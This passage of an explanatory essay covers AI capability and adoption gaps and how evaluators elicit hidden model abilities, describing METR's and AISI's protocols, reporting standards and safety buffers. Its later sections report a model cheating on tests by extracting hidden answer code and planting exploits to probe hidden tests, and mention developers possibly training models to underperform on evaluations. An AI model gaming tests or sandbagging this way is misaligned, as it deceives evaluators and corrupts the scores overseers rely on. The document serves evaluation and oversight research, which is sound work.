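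Another version of Cherny's story suggests that the overhang was smaller. Transcripts Wiki's *Boris Cherny on Claude Code*, an unofficial summary, says the tool was a poor fit for its users for the first few months because the model wasn't capable enough, and that Cherny had designed it for the model he expected six months later. Both versions could be true, since Anthropic's engineers knew the model well and could correct its code, so they may have found the tool useful long before most other programmers did.

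An experienced programmer's account in Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* also suggests that the model had to improve first. He writes that he can now build ambitious software with Claude Code without looking at the code, and his impression is that this wasn't possible before Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In an earlier article quoted in *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson instead argued that Opus 4.5 impressed people because Anthropic had changed the Claude Code harness, and that the model release itself mattered less.

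If Thompson is right, older models already had some of the ability and only needed a better product. Running an older model in the newer harness would test this directly, but neither writer reports doing so. METR found that Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 no measurable advantage over a simple scaffold, which is some evidence against his view, although METR tested long tasks without a person present. Thompson has also become less sure that AI companies' own harnesses matter so much. He managed, with difficulty, to build one as a personal project, and Microsoft now runs several companies' models in a single harness of its own.

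People who weren't programmers had to wait longer for a similar agent. According to Fortune (2026), Cherny explained that Anthropic gives new abilities to technical users first so that it can test them before building on them for a wider audience, which would make the delay deliberate. However, Transcripts Wiki says the idea for Cowork, Anthropic's later agent for general office work, came from watching a data scientist figure out how to open a terminal to run database queries. Within a week, the rest of his team was doing the same. Anthropic may have planned to reach such users eventually without knowing what they would want.

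### Restricted models in 2026

The public version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI had announced in August that it could not rule out the Critical level in this field. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a refusal isn't an attempt, so it doesn't show customers what the model would do if it didn't refuse, and a very dangerous model could look the same to them as a fairly harmless one. To check OpenAI's reason for the refusals, outside experts would need a version that doesn't refuse, which only OpenAI can give them.

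Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview as a whole only a limited release, so most people couldn't check even ordinary claims about its abilities. METR tested it but had too few long tasks to find its limit. That supports the view that the model was unusually capable, but a long time horizon doesn't measure how much damage an attacker could do with the model.

Such restrictions also affect people with good intentions. An attacker looking for a weakness in a hospital's network and an employee trying to fix it may ask nearly the same questions. If the model refuses both, the hospital loses some help, and the attacker may find another model. Restricting an ability is most useful when few other models offer it and the developer can give vetted users full access.

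Governments can also stop a company from offering a model it wants to sell. One Useful Thing reports that in 2026 government interventions temporarily cut off access to Claude Fable and GPT-5.6, two of the most powerful models. In *AI #175*, thezvi describes a precedent for using export controls on models or ordering a company to take one down with 90 minutes' notice. Fable came back after a few weeks, while GPT-5.6 was still waiting for a decision when he wrote. In his view, the order rested on a misunderstanding, and companies had since tightened some restrictions unnecessarily to reassure the government. He strongly criticizes the intervention, but his account shows how legal exposure can widen a deployment gap even after an order ends.

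### What heavy ChatGPT users do seven times as much of

OpenAI's main evidence for an adoption gap is a comparison of its own customers. In its January 2026 policy paper, OpenAI reports that a typical "power user" uses seven times as much of the models' "thinking capabilities" as a typical user. It measures this by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The typical user is the median subscriber to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, and the power user is at the 95th percentile of use.

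Much of the difference between power users and other users in their use of ChatGPT's thinking capabilities comes from how often they use it. Power users use almost three times as much reasoning per message. That doesn't explain the whole difference, so they must also send more messages, probably somewhat over twice as many. Someone who asks the same kind of question twice as often counts as using twice the thinking capabilities, even though the questions are no more ambitious.

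OpenAI also reports that its average employee uses 15 times as much as the typical Plus user. This compares an average with a median, which can exaggerate the difference. If four employees use 1 unit each and a fifth uses 26, the average is 6 but the median is 1. OpenAI's staff probably use ChatGPT more intensively than most subscribers, but the 15-fold figure is not a fair measure of the difference.

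Reasoning tokens are also a poor measure of how well someone uses a model. Difficult questions usually need more of them, but a model can also use more because a question is confusing. In OpenAI's experiment with the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher in the harness that used fewer tokens, so judging by token counts would have favored the worse harness.

The sevenfold difference between subscribers also doesn't prove that the typical one is missing out. Keen readers borrow many times as many books as the median library member, who may still be borrowing all the books she wants. To show a loss, OpenAI would need evidence that typical users would benefit from doing what heavy users do.

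As evidence, OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers at nearly 100 businesses, in which people who used more advanced features, such as data analysis and deep research, reported saving more time. It also cites GDPval, its test of 1,320 specialised tasks from 44 occupations, in which models could do about 70% of the tasks as well as industry experts. The test is more relevant to the size of the gap between capability and use, because it measures what the models can do rather than how customers differ. But it doesn't measure how many of those tasks a particular worker has, or how easily she could spot the failures in the other 30%.

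OpenAI's comparison of countries has similar problems. Subscribers in leading countries use three times as much reasoning per person as those in lagging ones, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest averages. OpenAI acknowledges that this is likely in part because the $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay for it may be especially keen. OpenAI also argues that its figures understate the overhang, because they leave out customers on the more expensive Pro plan and abilities available only to software developers.

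### Unused, unneeded or badly designed?

According to OpenAI, 19% of people who use ChatGPT Enterprise at least monthly have never tried data analysis, 14% have never tried reasoning, and 12% have never tried search. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that the 19% may have no data to analyse. It adds that the published numbers don't show that heavier use causes higher productivity, and that OpenAI would benefit most if everyone followed its advice. The survey doesn't show causation either, since people whose work suits AI will both use more features and save more time.

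Benedict Evans, another technology analyst, blames the product. In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), he argues that ChatGPT hasn't changed people's lives if they use it only a couple of times a week and can't think of anything to do with it on an average day. He thinks OpenAI talks about a gap to avoid admitting that it lacks clear product-market fit, meaning a product that many customers want. Evans notes that at least 90% of ChatGPT's users don't pay, and that advertising could allow OpenAI to give them its most powerful and expensive models. For those users, part of the apparent adoption gap is a deployment gap caused by cost. Cost doesn't explain the factor of seven, because OpenAI calculated it for paying customers on the same plan.

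OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, puts more of the responsibility on workers. In Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), he says they give AI tasks that are either too small, such as a simple web search, or too big, such as a billion-dollar business problem. Semafor replies that technology companies have failed before with good products that people didn't adopt, such as the Palm Pilot. According to The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*, Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI's head of products have also argued that models are ahead of the people using them. Both companies sell AI, and this explanation makes them look better than the alternatives would.

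Chatterji and Evans agree that many people make little use of ChatGPT, but they disagree about whether those people would get much more from it if they understood it better. OpenAI could help settle this by teaching a random sample of subscribers to use the advanced features, then comparing their work with other subscribers' work six months later. If the trained group kept using the features and did better work, Chatterji would have a good case. If most of them went back to their old habits, Evans's explanation would look more likely.

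### Knowledge, and time to catch up

Mollick's September 2026 essay in One Useful Thing supports the idea that people miss valuable uses, though he blames more than poor training. He argues that people get more from AI if they have deep knowledge of one subject, broad knowledge of others, taste, and a willingness to experiment. For example, AI-designed web pages often have a small extra heading above the main one, which designers call an "eyebrow". A user who knows the term can easily ask the model to leave it out, while someone who doesn't may not realise there is anything to ask for.

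One of his projects also shows how a model can make its work easier to check. He asked Anthropic's Fable 5.1 to reconstruct the novelist Umberto Eco's private library in 3D from videos, photographs and two catalogues. The model placed about 5,000 identified books among 27,000 shelf slots. It marked each book as certain, a guess or unknown, and used fog to show which bookcases the cameras had missed. Someone who knew nothing about Eco could at least see which parts not to trust.

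Mollick, who was about to publish a book on working with AI, says that current models can reliably do weeks of human work if someone guides them properly. His examples show that this is possible for an expert user who enjoys experimenting, but not how often it would work for an accountant with a deadline. If he is right that knowledge and taste matter, some of the adoption gap will remain even when everyone has access to the same models.

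Thompson, writing in the same month, thinks AI companies would benefit if models improved more slowly. Amodei had just called for the industry to "pace the frontier" for safety. Thompson accepts that this concern is probably sincere, but argues that rapid progress has created several overhangs, including one in capabilities, which a slowdown would give companies time to reduce. A product team that spends six months building around a model may see a much better one released before it finishes. Customers may also put off learning a tool they expect to change.

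Thompson's argument is plausible, but he admits that a commercial benefit doesn't prove a commercial motive. He also rejects the more extreme warnings about AI, so he has reasons to look for another explanation. A slowdown might not help the leading companies much, because their competitors would have the same extra time to build products. Microsoft could also collect some of the profit if its single harness works well with everyone's models.

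### When not using AI is sensible

Whether a model is worth using depends on how often it succeeds and how long a person needs to check its work. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand and a model produces a good one 70% of the time. The user spends 15 minutes on instructions and checking, catches nine out of ten failures and rewrites those reports by hand. On average she spends 15 + 0.27 × 60 minutes, or about 31 minutes, and saves 29. If instructions and checking take 45 minutes, she saves nothing.

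She also misses some failures, so in this example 3% of all reports go out with a mistake she would not have made herself. If each mistake takes more than about 16 hours of work to fix, the fixes take more time than she saves on the other reports. A lawyer filing documents in court may therefore be right to avoid a tool that suits a colleague drafting internal notes, even if the model is equally accurate for both.

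Price can also be a good reason to leave a capability unused. Fortune (2026) reports that the cost of tokens has shocked many business customers, and that Cherny tells them to compare the cost of Claude Code with that of an engineer doing the same work, rather than with a $20 coding assistant. That comparison is fair if the company would have paid an engineer to do the work. Otherwise, the company should compare the bill with what the result is worth.

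Not using a model is more likely to be a mistake when a person has suitable work, already pays for the feature and could check the answers quickly, but doesn't know the feature exists or tried it only once with a poor prompt. It can also become a mistake over time. The programmer who wrote for Second Thoughts would have had good reason not to hand over all his coding in summer 2025, but much less by the end of the year. He might have kept avoiding the tools for years because of an opinion that had once been correct.

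## Which evaluation practices reveal latent capabilities?

A developer can't decide whether to release an ability it doesn't know about. Testers uncover abilities most reliably by reading failed runs, fixing trivial causes of failure, and trying again with better tools and a larger token budget. There is good evidence that better tools and larger budgets help, some evidence for reading failed runs, and hardly any for letting experts explore a model freely. Reporting standards can make a developer describe how it searched for abilities, but they can't guarantee that it searched well.

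### METR's procedure, step by step

METR (2024) published one of the most detailed public procedures, an example protocol for measuring how dangerous a model might be when it acts on its own. The protocol includes elicitation guidelines, which are meant to help testers estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work themselves.

METR gives three reasons for testers to try to improve a model's performance rather than only test it as it is. Someone may steal or fine-tune the model. If it has many users, they will try many approaches that the testers didn't. And a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping the underlying ability. This is harder to hide if the testers try to improve the model's performance.

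The testers start with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps, and they give it a scaffold. At minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, run commands and see the output, and handle tasks that involve more text than it can read at once. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that performs best.

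Next, evaluators improve the agent on a development set of practice tasks. They find the most important causes of failure, fix them and rerun the tasks. They can stop once they have removed all the trivial failures and dealt with every other major kind. If new kinds of failure keep appearing, they can stop after dealing with the five biggest causes.

They run the agent on the separate test set only after that. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, METR's Beth Barnes contrasts this kind of protocol with an ordinary benchmark, which is usually just a set of data.

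The testers then sort the failures into three kinds:

- A spurious failure, such as a refusal or a truncated prompt, has an easy fix that would work for almost any task. Submitting an answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left also counts.
- A trade-off has an easy fix for one task that could cause problems in others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to check less would help there, but would do harm where mistakes are common.
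- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical idea.

Testers must correct every spurious failure in the test set but leave real failures uncorrected. They can either treat trade-offs as spurious, or try to fix them on the development set and count any that remain as failures.

It isn't always obvious whether a failure is spurious. METR suggests that a failure caused by a model's bad habit is spurious only if an attentive person without specialist knowledge could notice and correct it, and the model mostly errs in one direction. A model that always underestimates how hard its tasks are may need only a reminder, but one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates the difficulty needs better judgement, which is much harder to supply.

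METR also lists red flags for faulty scores. If an agent gets 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 in six attempts at the same task, the instructions may be ambiguous, the software may be crashing, or a lucky guess may earn a high score. Failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the testers have fitted the agent too closely to the development set. If the total falls significantly after testers exclude or repeat runs because of spurious failures, METR regards that as evidence that someone is manipulating the result.

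The testers should also try the whole procedure on a familiar model such as GPT-4, and could try it on a password-locked model with a known hidden ability. Finally, they write a report that explains why the agent fell short in each test run. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. A third party can read the transcripts to check that they followed the rules.

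The declaration about easy improvements covers only what the testers know. METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and, within a week, find one that produces a large gain.

In 2024, METR described its elicitation recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not carried out a full evaluation using the procedure, and had not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave differently. In its overview of the protocol, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do the elicitation within a month, but warned that correcting failures might take a lot of labour. It had much less than a month when it tested o1-preview later that year.

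METR used parts of the procedure in 2026, when it compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex. It looked for tasks on which a commercial agent had done much worse and read those transcripts for technical faults. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs. This check takes far less time than reading every failure, but it would miss a fault that affected all the scaffolds equally.

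### One agent, three scores

Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 test tasks. The testers read the other 60 runs and classify 25 of the failures as spurious, 10 as trade-offs and 25 as real. The agent's score ranges from 40% to 75%, depending on whether they count the spurious failures and the trade-offs as successes.

| Failures counted as successes | Score | What the score claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | The agent completed 40 tasks in this set-up |
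| Spurious | 65 | It would complete about 65 after easy repairs that suit almost any task |
| Spurious and trade-offs | 75 | It would complete about 75 if someone also adapted it to individual tasks |

The testers observed only the score of 40. The score of 65 is based on the assumption that the agent would have succeeded in all 25 runs without the trivial faults. The testers could check this by repairing the faults and repeating those runs. If the agent then completed 15 of the 25 tasks, its score would be 55.

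A company that wants to sell the agent as it is needs to know that it scores 40. The 65 (or the 55 from the repeated runs) is a better guide to what customers might get from it after some routine repairs. A safety team should pay attention to the 75, because an attacker may care about only one task and spend days adapting the agent to it. Even 75 isn't an upper limit, because METR calls a failure real if nobody can see an obvious fix, and a scaffold that took months to build might turn some of the 25 real failures into successes.

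In this example, the choice of counting rule affects the score more than chance does. If the agent scores 40 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 30% to 50%, but the highest and lowest scores in the table are 35 points apart. If the company's policy required extra safeguards at a score of 60, the agent would need them under two of the three rules.

The people who sort the failures therefore have considerable influence over the result. A tester who wants a particular score can lower it by calling a fixable problem real or raise it by calling bad reasoning spurious. METR acknowledges that sorting mistakes can also push the estimate either way. It requires a written explanation of each failure, which at least gives a reviewer something to check.

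In METR's work on o1, most of the remaining failures looked spurious, which is some evidence that sorting failures is worthwhile. But there seems to be no published experiment on whether two teams would sort the same failures in the same way. Such an experiment would take few resources, because both teams could work from the same transcripts without running the agent again. If they often disagreed, an agent's score would partly depend on who sorted its failures.

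### Reading thousands of runs

Large evaluations produce more text than people can read. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an early AISI study in which nine models each attempted 71 computer-security exercises ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. Many were longer than 10,000 words. If they averaged that length, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,260 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, to read them all. The researchers write that studying the agents' activity helped them guard against problems that would have undermined their claims about the models' capabilities.

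Testers can save time by having a language model search transcripts for refusals, formatting mistakes and signs of cheating. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this, but only if people check a representative sample of the model's judgements. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote this guidance for outside evaluators. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators find the parts of a run worth examining and check their interpretation against the transcript.

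Sometimes the fault is in the copy of the model being tested. The company running it may have compressed it to save money, set a shorter limit on the text it can read, or formatted its input incorrectly. These faults are hard to see in an average score, so the network advises testers to try a few tasks first and compare the results with scores published by the developer or others. This works only if someone has published scores from a copy without these faults.

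### AISI's checklist

METR's procedure produces a score, while UK AISI's checklist is mainly a guide to running elicitation experiments. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and says current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. One of the institute's teams spent two months agreeing on common practices.

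Before an experiment, researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, then run a small pilot study. They fix the worst failures, give the model suitable tools and work through the prompting techniques that might help, including step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic omitted step-by-step reasoning from some of its tests in 2024, and a checklist is a good way to prevent such omissions. AISI's researchers also report what didn't work, so that colleagues don't waste time trying it again.

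AISI also considers who might use each technique. A lone amateur may be able to write a clever prompt but not build a system in which several copies of a model criticise one another. An evaluation that includes such a system is therefore better evidence of what well-resourced attackers could do than of what amateurs could do.

AISI cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. That is a reason to take elicitation seriously, but it isn't evidence that researchers find more with the checklist than without it. AISI could test this by giving two similar teams the same model and only one of them the checklist.

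### Keeping some tasks back

AISI and the international network advise testers to divide their tasks into separate groups. As a starting point, the network suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for improving prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Testers shouldn't look at the final group until they have finished making improvements. According to the network, reporting results from tasks also used for tuning is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

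Choosing the best of many prompts by its test score can overstate an agent's success rate. Suppose testers try 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and the agent's true success rate is 40% with every prompt. If the results are independent, the best prompt will score about 53% on average through luck alone. On fresh tasks, the agent will succeed about 40% of the time with that prompt. In practice the difference is usually smaller, because hard tasks tend to be hard with every prompt.

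Holding tasks back makes the final score less precise. If a tester keeps 25 of 100 tasks for the end, a score of 40% on those 25 has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. The network accepts that its percentages are only a rule of thumb, and that a tester with a very large number of tasks needn't use most of them for tuning.

### Has the agent run out of tokens?

Plotting success against the token budget can show whether a test stopped too early. METR records how many tokens each run had used when it finished, and counts the run as a failure at any smaller budget. One set of runs with a limit of 8 million tokens therefore also provides estimates for 1, 2 and 4 million without further runs. If the curve flattens before the limit, more tokens probably won't help much, but if it is still rising, the test needs a larger budget.

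METR quadrupled the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code because the score curve hadn't clearly levelled off. This turned out to be a false alarm, but METR could only learn that by running the larger test.

The estimates for small budgets may be too low because METR tells agents how many tokens they have left. An agent that is about to run out may submit whatever it has, but one with 6 million tokens left has no reason to do so. A tester who needs to know what a model can do with 2 million tokens should therefore rerun the test with that limit.

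AISI's results with larger budgets are strong evidence for this practice, at least in computer security.

### Testing without refusals

Refusals accounted for two of the zero scores in the ARTEMIS experiment. When a model refuses a dangerous task, testers don't learn whether it could have completed the task. METR (2026) therefore received two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation: the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restrictions. It also had access to the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex.

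*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) recommends testing models both with and without safeguards. Results with safeguards show how well the safeguards work, while results without them are closer to what someone might get after bypassing them.

Removing a model's safeguards doesn't always raise its score. McCaslin and colleagues note that in two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, the version of o1 with safeguards did better than the version without. They suggest the training used to make a model more willing to help may also make it less capable. Testers who want to know the most a model can do should therefore run both versions and use the higher score.

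### Open-ended exploration

A prepared test can reveal only abilities that somebody thought to include. Letting people with different backgrounds explore a model might uncover others, since a chemist and an accountant will try different things. METR has begun to use less structured tasks, and its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight, as part of its evidence on what agents can do.

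It is hard to say how well a mixed group of experts can find latent capabilities. The AI Dungeon players found something that OpenAI's tests had missed, but they were a large crowd rather than a small team of experts. No controlled study seems to have compared a mixed group of experts with a group of programmers, or with an ordinary test that costs the same. Researchers would also have to check whether the discoveries were repeatable, because someone who tries hundreds of things will succeed at some by luck.

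### A second team

METR's guidelines suggest asking a second team to try to beat the first team's score. The best evidence for this practice comes from Stein-Perlman's examples, in which outsiders got much higher scores than Anthropic and Meta had reported. Nobody set these cases up as contests, and he chose them to illustrate bad elicitation, so they don't show how often a second team would succeed.

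METR's comparison of its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex was closer to a deliberate attempt to raise the original score. Neither commercial agent did measurably better, which gives readers more reason to trust that score. But METR was checking its own work, and an independent team might have tried ideas that METR didn't think of.

A second team needs the same access to the model as the first and enough time to understand the model. It should also have to show its improvement on tasks that neither team has used for tuning. Otherwise it might score higher only because it fitted its agent more closely to the test.

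### When a score is too high

Most of these practices raise scores, so testers also have to guard against overestimating a model that has memorised answers. METR says developers shouldn't train models on the solutions to test tasks and should filter the training data to remove them. Before throwing a task out, METR wants specific evidence of memorisation, such as long passages copied from a known solution, or a complete program written in one go when the task normally takes a lot of debugging. A surprisingly high score isn't enough. Without that rule, testers could discard a model's best results just because they were impressive.

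Faults in a test can also make a wrong answer count as right. METR applies a stricter rule to these spurious successes because a developer might be tempted to explain away an inconvenient high score. Under this rule, testers should change and repeat a task only if it has a clear bug, or if people who try it again find it significantly easier than the original human results suggested.

Cheating caused the most trouble in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Elsewhere, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in its ReAct scaffold, and its estimate of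 the model's time horizon varied enormously depending on how it treated the runs with cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval extended up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

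METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This was a sensible judgement given the evidence, but extrapolating from a trend is least reliable when a model departs from it.

Testers could also close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, much as they would after a spurious failure. A success without cheating would then show that the model could do the task. The network recommends turning off internet access where the task doesn't need it and carefully isolating the test environment. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often models cheat.

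Cheating on a test can reveal an ability the test wasn't designed to measure. A model that breaks into a hidden test suite during a programming test has shown some skill at finding weaknesses in software, though it hasn't shown that it can write the assigned program. A safety team should record that skill even if the run counts as a failure on the programming test.

Mistakes in analysis can also inflate results after the test is over. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake reduced the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The effect on earlier models was smaller, so the mistake had also made progress look somewhat faster than it was. Such errors are easier to find if testers keep and share the original results.

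### What a reporting standard can require

Readers can judge a low score only if they know how the testers tried to get a higher one. STREAM, a standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, and three of them concern elicitation. A developer has to state which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active and whether testers tried to get around them, and what techniques it used to bring out the model's abilities. For full marks on the last, it must also give details such as the tools, the token limit, the prompt design and any fine-tuning data.

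STREAM's criterion about model versions would have prevented much of the confusion over o1. To meet it in full, a developer must say whether it tested the version it released and, if not, estimate how much the two versions' abilities differ. STREAM also addresses Stein-Perlman's complaint that companies don't say what result would change their minds. The developer must state which scores would suggest that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before the test.

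Some details could help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues would let a developer leave these out of its published report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms in the report that it has seen them. This is a reasonable compromise, but readers have to trust that body's judgement.

STREAM grades the quality of reports rather than tests, so a developer could run a weak test, describe it perfectly and get full marks. The report would still be useful, because an expert could see that the test was weak, but the standard can't make the developer run a better one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to three companies' reports from spring 2025, written before the standard existed. Comparing these with later reports would better show whether the standard has changed developers' behaviour.

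VERSIO-AI is a similar checklist for academic papers, and is still open to comments. Gringras and Salahshoor proposed its 13 items after finding that most papers on reasoning models didn't say whether the reasoning mode was on. They intend it for use alongside existing standards for medical research. They want journals to enforce it, and funders to require the information and pay for access to better models.

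Several modest weaknesses in a test set-up can add up to a large loss in measured performance. If nine aspects of the set-up, such as the model's tools or reasoning mode, each preserve 95% of its performance, and their effects are independent, only 63% remains. At 90% each, 39% remains. In practice the effects aren't independent, since more reasoning can sometimes make up for a poor scaffold, but if a paper reports none of the nine details, its results could be far below what the model can do.

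VERSIO-AI could make researchers disclose that they tested an old model without tools, but only repeating the study could show whether a better model would have succeeded. Developers may also be voluntarily disclosing less. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the 2026 AI Index, which reports that the average score on an index of companies' transparency fell from 58 to 40 over that index's last two editions.

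### Rules and outside evaluators

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets conditions for the tests themselves, which goes further than a reporting standard. According to the international network, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it reflects what the testers meant to measure rather than a fault in the set-up, externally valid if it also holds outside the test, and reproducible if others can get the same result.

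These requirements give a regulator grounds to object if a truncated prompt caused a low score, or if a developer tested a model without tools that its customers use every day. They can't reveal an ability that nobody has written a test for. A regulator without access to the model would also have trouble proving that better elicitation was possible.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy can require staff to test for particular dangers and compare the results with set thresholds. Outsiders can also examine Anthropic's Risk Reports. But the company writes the policy and can revise it, as it did when it doubled the interval between rounds of tests. The policy helps most against carelessness, because skipping a required test clearly breaks a rule, and helps less when a team runs the test badly.

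Outside evaluators can catch some of what a company misses, but the terms of their access can limit what they publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on information not yet public. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It published its report on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under the same kind of agreement.

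An evaluator in this position can put pressure on a developer by publishing a higher score or by saying that it didn't have enough time or access, but it generally can't make the developer provide more time or access. A law or contract guaranteeing access and the right to publish would give the evaluator more power than another reporting checklist would.

### Safety buffers

Even after thorough testing, someone may find a better prompt or build a better scaffold. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend a safety buffer, in which the developer estimates how much such enhancements could improve a model after release and introduces safeguards early enough to cover the improved version too.

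Suppose a developer believes that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would be dangerous even without enhancements. If it expects later enhancements to improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, it should apply the safeguards to any model trained with at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If it expects a twentyfold gain, the top of the range that AISI cites, the threshold falls to 5 × 10²⁴.

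A buffer allows for abilities that testers have missed or that nobody yet knows how to bring out, though it doesn't reveal them. It can make a developer act before a test shows that a model is dangerous, which no reporting standard can do. But its size is hard to choose because gains vary so much between tasks, as Toolformer's did. A buffer large enough for the most improvable ability could lead to needless safeguards for many others.

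A developer that runs a model on its own computers can test new scaffolds as they appear and tighten the safeguards if its buffer proves too small. But if the developer has published the model's weights, its buffer has to cover anything anyone might later do with the model.

METR suggests checking whether safety margins are large enough by later measuring what agents can do and comparing the results with what testers projected. If developers published the best score they obtained at release and the best score anyone had obtained from the same model a year later, they could base their safety margins on a record of past errors. They would have to keep old models available for testing and use tasks that hadn't leaked into training data in the meantime.
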